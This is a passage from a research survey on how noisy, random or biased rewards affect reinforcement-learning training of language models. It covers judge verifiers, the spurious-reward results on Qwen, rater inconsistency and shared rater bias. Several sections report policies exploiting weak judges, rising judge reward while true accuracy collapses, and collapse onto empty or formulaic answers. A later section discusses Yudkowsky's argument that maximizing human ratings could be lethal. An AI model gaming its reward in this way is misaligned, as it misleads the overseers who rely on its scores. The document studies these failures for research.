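| AceMath-7B reward model | Maths, with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Judges lean toward accepting, though the last row shows that a model-based verifier can also be too strict. Every J in the table is well above zero, so if the errors were random, training would improve the policy in all five cases. Actual training runs with judges have been less reliable than that.

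Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests in their Python experiment with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. One run used a judge with 4 billion parameters and another used one with 30 billion. They tested both policies by running the programs.

| Reward during training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 87.1 | 86.9 |
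| 4-billion-parameter judge | 70.4 | 65.2 |

Training with the larger judge gave results close to those from training with the real tests. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller judge had lower precision.

Training with the smaller judge also gave a worse result than reversing the rewards of 40% of groups at random, which had left the same model at about 81. The number of errors alone can't easily explain this, which suggests that the policy was learning from a pattern in them. But each judge had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues did not identify an exploit. Precision also falls when a policy writes fewer correct programs, so the judge's low precision may be partly a result of the policy's decline. The surviving records also don't show whether the judge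 runs handled missing code blocks the same way as the other runs.

Huang and colleagues documented a judge's failure in more detail. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognize correct maths answers that the rules had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, fine-tuning raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used the judge to train a policy. To estimate the true reward, they had GPT-4o score a sample of the policy's outputs at regular intervals. GPT-4o's grades closely matched those of human annotators.

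The two rewards agreed for about 450 steps. After that, the fine-tuned judge's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell, and accuracy on the maths tests collapsed. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, compared with 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the judge that Huang and colleagues had not fine-tuned. They later found that the untuned judge had serious weaknesses too, and they suspect that the policy was not strong enough to exploit them.

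More generally, some judges accept empty or formulaic answers, and in several experiments policies have collapsed onto these.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. The judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives an output more opportunities to influence the judge. That may be right, but this judge was also twice as large and trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

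A judge's accuracy on a fixed test gives developers some indication of whether training with it will improve the policy. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. But a judge's accuracy can change as the policy changes. In an experiment with medical rubrics, a weak judge gave the policy credit for more and more criteria as training went on, and the share of this new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

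### Structure against rate in 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies they survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They distinguish random errors, false positives that the policy can exploit, and systematic errors that it cannot exploit. Errors of the third kind lower accuracy gradually or do little harm, and the survey puts both the leaky tests and Zhu and Kang's wrong keys in this group.

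The wrong keys don't fit there very well, because the policy received far more reward from them than from correct keys, so it clearly exploited them. The damage may have stayed limited because, as with the leaky tests, each wrong answer is rewarded on only one problem. A word or format that a judge always accepts is rewarded on every problem, so each reward for it makes the next one more likely. If that is the important difference, it would help developers to ask how many prompts a single trick would work on, as well as how often the verifier is wrong.

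The rate still matters within each kind of error, for wrong keys as well as for random flips.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the 46 were on maths, few used policies with more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects across studies but not their size. Relying on Qwen is a particular problem for maths, because some Qwen models improve on well-known tests even when the rewards contain no information about correctness.

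## Why did some models improve when rewarded at random?

The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for maths. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was correct. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards seemed to provide almost three quarters of the benefit.

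Shao and colleagues repeated the same training on several models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, and most scored about the same or worse. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, coin-toss rewards changed the score by only 0.6 points. Researchers disagree about what explains the 21-point gain.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

The fact that most of the rewarded answers may be correct doesn't explain why random rewards work, because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and four of the eight are rewarded at random. On average, three of the rewarded answers are correct, and so are three of the unrewarded ones. The update then makes three correct answers more likely and the other three less likely, with equal weight.

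The general proof is short. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. The coin treats all answers alike, so they all have the same expected advantage, and equal numbers that add up to zero must each be zero. The update for an answer is its advantage multiplied by the direction that makes the answer more probable. Since the coin toss doesn't depend on the answer:

expected update = expected advantage × average direction = 0

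Shao and colleagues tried random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points with each. At 0.001, only about one group of responses in 63 contains a reward, so the policy learned from roughly one of the 64 problems in each step.

The policy can still drift randomly, as in Plesner and colleagues' runs at a 50% flip rate, but random drift alone should lower the score about as often as it raises it. Either something in the algorithm favors one direction, or this model had an unusually easy way to improve on this test.

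### Does clipping strengthen old habits?

Clipping can break the symmetry because the pull back toward the permitted range, which Plesner and colleagues derived, remains even when a coin toss decides the reward. In Shao and colleagues' setup, the policy wrote 1,024 answers at a time and learned from them in eight batches, so it changed before it reached the later batches. The permitted range extended 20% above and below each token's probability when the answer was written.

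Clipping affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, while a token with a probability of 0.02 hits it at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore keeps the probabilities of rare tokens low while those of common tokens can rise, so the policy does more of what it already tends to do.

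Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and made up the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, but only 28% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, and that increase is a little under half of the actual gain.

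Other models either had no habit of writing code for random rewards to strengthen, or were less accurate when they wrote code. OLMo2-7B never wrote code. A fine-tuned version wrote code in 98% of its answers, but got 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

Shao and colleagues also tested the habit by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in over 99% of its answers, and it gained at least the 15 points it had gained from a prompt that made it start with Python. Egashira and colleagues used the same trigger, and it left Qwen3-1.7B-Base with an accuracy of 0.6%. The effects differed because writing code was associated with better answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and much worse answers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

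The use of code in answers can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers with code, rewarding format alone stopped helping, but training on incorrect labels still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also improved its score.

The argument that clipping causes the improvement is based on runs without it. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the model no longer improved reliably, although some runs still reached high scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model, data and main settings, but their runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

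That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary part is random and averages zero. Random pushes partly cancel, so after *n* updates their total is only about √*n* times the size of a single push, while the total of a steady push is *n* times its size. A steady push one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 300 updates, or fewer than 40 steps in Shao and colleagues' setup.

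The dispute is still open. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their original abstract, but their revised abstract, from February 2026, presents clipping as the explanation. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not improve reasoning consistently and sometimes made it worse. Two groups ran nearly the same experiment and got opposite results, so differences between individual runs are probably large compared with the effect of clipping.

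### Had the model already seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of them, despite seeing only the incomplete text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

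These numbers are hard to explain without memorization, and the pattern of gains is also consistent with it. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a competition whose problem text it could sometimes complete. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, flawed rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards still did clearly better. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

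To test this further, Wu and colleagues generated sums of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen. Few answers would match exactly, so they gave partial credit for close ones. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability.

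They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are long calculations with awkward decimals, where writing code that never runs may not help much. A model could therefore fail to improve on them even if its gains on MATH-500 came from a useful habit. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by recalling stored answers.

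Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see which layers produced the improvement. They identify layers 18 to 20 as where the model starts to retrieve a stored answer, and report that strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raises or lowers the score on contaminated tests. They found no comparable pattern in Llama.

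This is good evidence that Qwen retrieves some answers from memory. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from retrieval, partly because Yan and colleagues counted every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorized. That would include any problem that the model began to solve because it wrote more code. They also found a small gain on LiveMathBench that memory doesn't easily explain. The model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and they think it had learned to lay out its solutions better.

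### How much of the gain is formatting?

An untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt. The table uses measurements by Shao and colleagues to compare training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with changing only its prompt.

| Change | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None (default prompt) | 49.4% |
| Trained on correct answers | 78.5% |
| Trained on coin tosses | 70.8% |
| Trained to put an answer in the requested box | 63.2% |
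| Prompt from another research project, no training | 63.2% |
| First sentence "Let's solve this using Python", no training | 64.4% |
| A paragraph of Latin filler text before the problem, no training | 68.8% |

Meaningless filler text improved the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues note that randomly chosen filler doesn't always help, so this gain was partly luck. Still, if filler can raise a test score this much, the test is a poor measure of what the model learned in training.

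With the default prompt, the scoring software could read only 78.9% of the model's answers. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, fixing the format alone would raise the score to about 62.6%, close to the 63.2% the model reached when Shao and colleagues rewarded it only for format. Formatting could therefore account for about 13 of the 21 points. Formatting can't explain the effect of the filler text, which made only a few more answers readable.

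Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was too low because the evaluation wrapped each question in a dialogue template, which a base model has not learned to use. The untrained model scored much higher without the template, and most of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. Formatting and memorization can both contribute to a gain, since a model may have memorized an answer but fail to present it properly until training corrects the format.

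Lv and colleagues' experiment with reasoning phrases shows the same difficulty. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for using these phrases, regardless of correctness, raised its MATH-500 score from 5% to about 70%, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model before any such training. More than half of the gain may therefore reflect how Lv and colleagues prompted and scored the model at the start. Some of the rest may come from memorization, because Wu and colleagues found that this model, too, could complete 21.2% of the problems from partial text.

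The error in the phrase reward was also systematic, not random. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the error had a helpful trigger, because it favored a specific property of the output that tends to accompany a worked solution. The reward therefore pushed the policy consistently in a useful direction until the policy overdid that property.

### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination or clipping is the main cause. They found that under random rewards, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its outputs more predictable, and that entropy rises without clipping. Scores improved in some runs with clipping and in some without, so lower entropy can't be the cause either. Making a policy more predictable helps only if it settles on good outputs.

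Chen and colleagues think the model's strength on the training problems matters more. Besides Qwen models, they trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew out of control and the score crashed. It also improved with clipping. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they switched to harder training problems.

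These results show that random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen. Contamination could still explain the gains, because Chen and colleagues say that their distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500.

Their theory has a larger gap. It calculates how much of the signal in favor of correct answers random rewards destroy. In a group of *G* answers with *c* correct ones:

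expected loss = *c* × (*G* − *c*) ÷ *G*

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits the smoother learning curves of strong models, although the loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct. But the loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards leave no signal for strong or weak models. The formula can therefore explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

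### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a measuring tool, because if the reward contains no information about correctness, any improvement must come from the model, its inputs or the training procedure. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points of its original training and trained each for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

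| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

The next version came from shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a stage with more carefully chosen data. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%. The model can't have memorized these problems because they were new, so a large gain doesn't require contamination.

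Half of the runs produced most of the average improvement, though. Four of the eight ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended, on average, close to where they started. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

Some of the average gain may come from this spread. Suppose random updates move half of the runs up and half down by the same distance on the log-odds scale that Rad and colleagues use. If the runs start at 13.5% and move by 3, half end at 76% and half at 1%. Their average is 38%, even though the moves cancel on the log-odds scale. A model that starts near 50%, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on MATH-500, would not gain in this way.

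How much a model gains from random rewards depends on the model as well as on luck. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the older version, the older version gained 0.6 points and the newer one gained 4.5. With answers written by the newer version, the older one gained 2.9 points and the newer one gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' theory can't explain the difference between the versions, because both learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded answers.

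In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and rewards, so the successful runs must have brought out an ability the model already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this ability may be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably. The best run also needs careful interpretation, because picking it requires a test with known answers, which brings back information the random rewards left out.

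### The choice of training problems

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared training on a narrow set of 100 maths prompts with training on broad sets of 10,000 mixed prompts, using a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at maths when trained on the narrow set. When trained on the broad set drawn from ordinary chatbot conversations, it hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

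OLMo 3, a newer model, did not improve with either training set. After fine-tuning on examples but before any reinforcement learning, it solved 86% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After about 400 steps on the narrow set, it solved about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. On the broad set, its entropy rose sharply at about the same point and all three scores collapsed.

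Clay and colleagues explain that training on a narrow set of prompts makes the policy more certain of what it already tends to do in that domain, which helped Qwen and hurt OLMo, while a broad set makes its behavior more varied. The narrow sets also differ in size from the broad ones and repeat each prompt far more often, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of breadth. The fall from 86% is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models benefit, unless the training problems were much harder for OLMo 3 than GSM8K.

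The experiments suggest several causes, whose relative importance varies between models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, better formatting, more use of code and recall of memorized answers all probably contributed, and the estimates of their effects overlap. It is still unclear why random updates so often strengthen these behaviors when the updates average to zero.

### What this says about noise tolerance

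A gain under random rewards shows that the model could already do better than its starting score suggested, not that reward quality is unimportant. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen problems it had real room to improve on, only correct rewards helped reliably. OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones.

The coin-toss result also gives noise experiments a baseline to subtract, as the phrase reward did for Lv and colleagues' flips. If a noisy verifier raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 25 points, it would preserve 86% of the total gain from correct rewards, but only 47% of the 7.7 points that correct rewards add beyond coin tosses.

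A study of reward errors now needs several controls:

- The untrained model should get a fair test, with several prompts, with and without a dialogue template, and with a few worked examples. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat this kind of prompting, which costs nothing.
- One run should use random rewards and another should reward only the format, both with the same settings as the main run. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a diagnostic.
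- The test should include problems that are newer than the model or freshly generated, but similar in kind to the training problems.
- More than one model family should take part, since a habit that helps Qwen may be absent or harmful elsewhere.
- Each setting needs enough repeated runs to show the spread, with average final scores rather than the best run. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, eight runs of one setting split into large gains and almost none.

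## Do inconsistent human ratings do less harm than biased ones?

The experiments with checkers and judges suggest that a bias shared by many human raters, such as a preference for longer answers, is more dangerous than inconsistent ratings. But one of the first tests of flawed ratings found that inconsistency did the most harm.

### An early test on translation

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber trained models to translate German and Chinese into English. The model learned from a single score for each translation it produced. The score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and it stood in for an expert's rating.

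To imitate human raters, the researchers rounded these scores, added random scatter to them, or skewed them. They estimated the scatter from crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, where a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80. They skewed the scores, which lay between 0 and 1, by raising each one to a fixed power, above 1 to imitate a harsh rater or below 1 to imitate a generous one.

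With undistorted scores, training improved German translations by 2.82 BLEU points and Chinese ones by 1.08. The table shows how the distortions changed these gains.

| Flaw in the scores | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Rounded to six or more levels | None |
| Rounded to two levels | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| A fifth of the variance of human ratings | None |
| The full variance of human ratings | About 30% smaller |
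| Skew, most settings | At most 10% smaller |
| Skew, harshest setting | Up to 35% smaller |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that variance was the most harmful of the three. But their skew kept the translations in the right order, so it was not a bias in the harmful sense. Only the harshest setting, the fourth power, did much damage. It turns a rating of 0.3 into 0.008, so a mediocre translation earns almost the same reward as a terrible one. The experiment included no raters who preferred fluent mistranslations to clumsy but accurate translations, a bias that would change the order.

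The 30% loss from variance may also partly reflect slower learning, because the models were still improving when the researchers measured it. These runs made only one pass through the data. With undistorted scores, going from one pass to five raised the German gain from 2.82 to 6.73 points.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied how consistently real raters judge translations. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 students compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha between raters was only 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. When students judged the same item twice, their agreement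 with themselves averaged 0.40 for the ratings and 0.51 for the comparisons.

The students disagreed partly because they used different parts of the scale. Rescaling each student's ratings to the same average and spread raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight students whose own ratings were most consistent raised it to 0.51. A model trained with rewards estimated from the 800 rated translations improved by more than one BLEU point. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping site had failed, which Kreutzer and colleagues attribute to unreliable ratings. The texts also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results was due to reliability.

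Both studies predate the use of RLHF in chatbots. They show that inconsistent ratings can be a serious practical problem, but they provide little evidence about shared bias. If all 16 students had overrated fluent mistranslations, they would have agreed with one another more, and a filter for consistency would have kept their ratings.

### What averaging removes

Developers can reduce inconsistency by collecting more ratings. If raters err independently, with a shared bias and some individual scatter, then for the average of *n* ratings:

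expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ *n*

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose answer A deserves 6 out of 10 and answer B deserves 5.5, and individual ratings scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that B is longer, and compare raters who ignore length with raters who all add one point for it. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the worse answer, B, gets the higher average this often:

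| Ratings per answer | Raters ignore length | Raters add a point for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
| 100 | 4% | 96% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | Almost always |

With one rating per answer, the result is close to a coin toss whether or not the raters are biased, so removing the bias would help only a little. With 100 ratings, the bias determines the result, because additional ratings make the result more likely to be right if the raters are unbiased and more likely to be wrong if they are biased.

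Developers rarely collect 100 ratings of one answer, but training a reward model has a similar effect. The model learns from thousands of comparisons, so mistakes that favor long answers in some comparisons and short answers in others largely cancel, but a consistent preference for long answers remains.

Ratings can also be less independent than they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that raters often work in large teams, with the same employer, schedule and material. They use a standard formula for such clusters, in which *N* is the number of raters, *n* is the team size and ρ is the correlation within a team:

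effective number of ratings = *N* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and ratings within each team have a correlation of 0.1, their ratings contain only as much information as 48 independent ones. Making the five teams larger would never raise this number above 50. Adding more teams would help if the teams' errors differ.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with a bias that adding more teams would not remove. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other strain, may make raters favor replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a share *f* of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of preferring the comforting reply by δ, the overall probability rises by *f* × δ. This increase does not depend on the number of raters or the correlation between them.

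In one of their examples, the state affects 20% of labels and shifts them by 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Policy training can enlarge this small shift. A reward model that fits the labels exactly would score the comforting reply 0.12 higher. With a KL penalty as light as the one in *DeepSeekMath*, the theoretically optimal policy would multiply the odds of the comforting reply over the other by about 20. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

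The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured whether the effect exists in a real RLHF system, or how large it is. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their paper as a plan for an audit.

### The argument from systematic human error

Some writers on AI alignment expect biased ratings to have far worse effects than excessive comfort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a well-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that predicts human ratings as well as possible must therefore predict these errors too, including the higher scores people give to outputs they wrongly like. Yudkowsky concludes that a system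 that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

Random errors don't lead to this conclusion, because a system can't predict them and gains nothing by trying.

In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimistic character Simplicia points out that neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even when wrong labels far outnumber right ones, provided the right label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. If that result carries over, she asks, why would biased human ratings cause death rather than a small loss of performance?

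In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The network still recognized 91% of new digits. They also tested 20 noisy labels for every clean one, with some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

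These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because a digit has ten possible labels. With 20 evenly spread random labels for each clean one, a picture of a 3 is labeled 3 about 14% of the time and each other digit 9.5% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, certain networks can tolerate evenly spread errors on up to (*K* − 1) ÷ *K* of the labels, where *K* is the number of possible labels. This limit is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a comparison between two answers, which is also the rate at which random flips bring Youden's J to zero.

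Simplicia's objection succeeds against the idea that any regular error is dangerous, because the regular errors Rolnick and colleagues tested did little more harm than random ones. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where most raters make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The most common label for such pairs is then wrong, and a network that learns the most common label learns the mistake. Rolnick and colleagues increased the regular errors only until the right and wrong labels were equally common, so they didn't test this case.

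Their networks also couldn't choose which digits to label, whereas a policy in RLHF chooses its own outputs and can move toward the kinds of answers that people misjudge. A bias can therefore do harm even if most of the original labels are right. Suppose raters usually pick the better answer, but each extra page makes them slightly more likely to pick an answer. A reward model may learn to add a small bonus per page, and the policy can then write answers much longer than any that the raters saw.

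How much of this happens depends on what the network learns from the labels. In the discussion below his dialogue, Davis cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between two kinds of video classifier. One kind predicts what label a person would give, so it might label a video "apple" if the video offers the person $100 to call it an apple. The other kind models what is in the video, much as a person does, so the offer should not affect its label. Davis thinks reasoning about perfect maximizers can't show which kind a given training method produces, and considers this an empirical question. Experiments on rating errors don't answer it either, because they measure losses in accuracy or preference, and none tests a system that could do what Yudkowsky fears.

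### Unbiased noise in preference labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) provide the clearest measurements of inconsistency in preference labels, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences disagreed with a trusted judgement. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and corrupted some of them, at different rates. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model on the corrupted labels to summarize posts and hold conversations.

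Gao and colleagues produced errors in three ways: flipping preferences at random, making errors more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and adding random noise to each answer's score before comparing the scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the rate matters more than the type.

But none of the three types was biased toward long answers, flattering answers or any other kind, so the result doesn't show that bias is as harmless as inconsistency.

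The harm grew faster at higher noise rates. Below 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the trained model beat its starting version, by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it slightly worse at 50%. This pattern is consistent with the change in J. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels lowers J from 0.8 to 0.6, which removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 45% removes half.

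Gao and colleagues used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy doesn't write new answers during training and receive rewards for them, so it has less opportunity to produce answers that a flawed reward scores too highly and learn from them. In the experiments with planted triggers, most of the damage from biased errors came from that process.

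### Errors that depend on the answers

More recent work gives up the assumption that every comparison is equally easy to get wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the probability of a flipped label depend on the length of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model scores them. Long answers, for example, are tiring to read and so may lead to more mistakes. If *p* is the true probability that people prefer an answer and ε is the probability of a flip for that pair:

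observed preference = (1 − ε) × *p* + ε × (1 − *p*)

When the flip rate ε is below one half, flips pull the preference toward an even split but don't reverse it. When ε is above one half, most labels favor the wrong answer.

The features in this model describe the pair of answers as a whole, such as their average length and the size of the difference between them. They stay the same if the answers are swapped. The model can therefore represent a rater who gets careless with long texts and so is inconsistent on certain prompts. It cannot directly represent a rater who always favors the longer text, which is a bias that a policy can exploit.

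*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models on what it calls systematic shift noise, meant to imitate raters who misjudge how strong a preference is. Each affected label moves one level up or down with equal probability, so the errors favor neither answer overall. Despite its name, this noise is much closer to random error than to bias by the definitions used for verifiers.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared feature-dependent errors with uniform errors at the same rates, from 10% to 40%. Their policies controlled simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, and learned from comparisons of pairs of movements. Depending on the version, the feature-dependent errors fell on pairs that looked alike, pairs that differed greatly in the force applied to the joints, or pairs about which the reward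 model was least certain.

The results were mixed. In some settings, errors that depended on features harmed RIME, a method designed to filter out wrong labels, much more than uniform errors did. Methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings, presumably because RIME's filter relies on errors having no pattern. But on the walker, errors linked to joint force did less harm than uniform errors, and the difference grew as the error rate rose. The harm from patterned errors therefore also depends on which comparisons they affect and whether they push the policy in a consistent direction. These tasks are very different from language tasks, although Li and colleagues also found that language models acting as raters made errors that resembled the patterned kind.

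### When most raters share a mistake

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) comes closest to testing Yudkowsky's case on a language model. The researchers started from a large set of questions designed to expose 29 cognitive biases. In a classic example, people judge whether a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

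For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with one that showed the bias. They then generated preference labels in fixed proportions, trained a reward model on them and used it to train Mistral-7B with GRPO. The table shows how often the policy gave the correct answer on 2,900 test questions.

| Labels favoring the correct answer : the biased answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
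| 1 : 1 | 47.9% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% |

When the labels were evenly split, the policy stayed near its starting point. When three quarters of them favored the biased answer, the policy learned to give that answer almost every time, because it had the higher reward. It gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, whereas matching the simulated raters' three-to-one split would have made it correct about a quarter of the time.

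This is strong evidence that training can amplify a shared mistake, but it doesn't show that bias is worse than an equal amount of random error. Every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so randomly reversing 75% of correct labels would have produced practically the same data. The policy failed because most labels were wrong. Code, not people, generated the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how often real raters get so many labels wrong.

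Giving less weight to labels that a judge model considered biased undid much of the damage. With the three-to-one labels, this raised accuracy to 67.6%. The method worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the policy improved by more than 80 points over ordinary training. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. More labels from the same simulated raters would not have helped, because they would have lacked the information that the judge supplied.

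### The missing comparison

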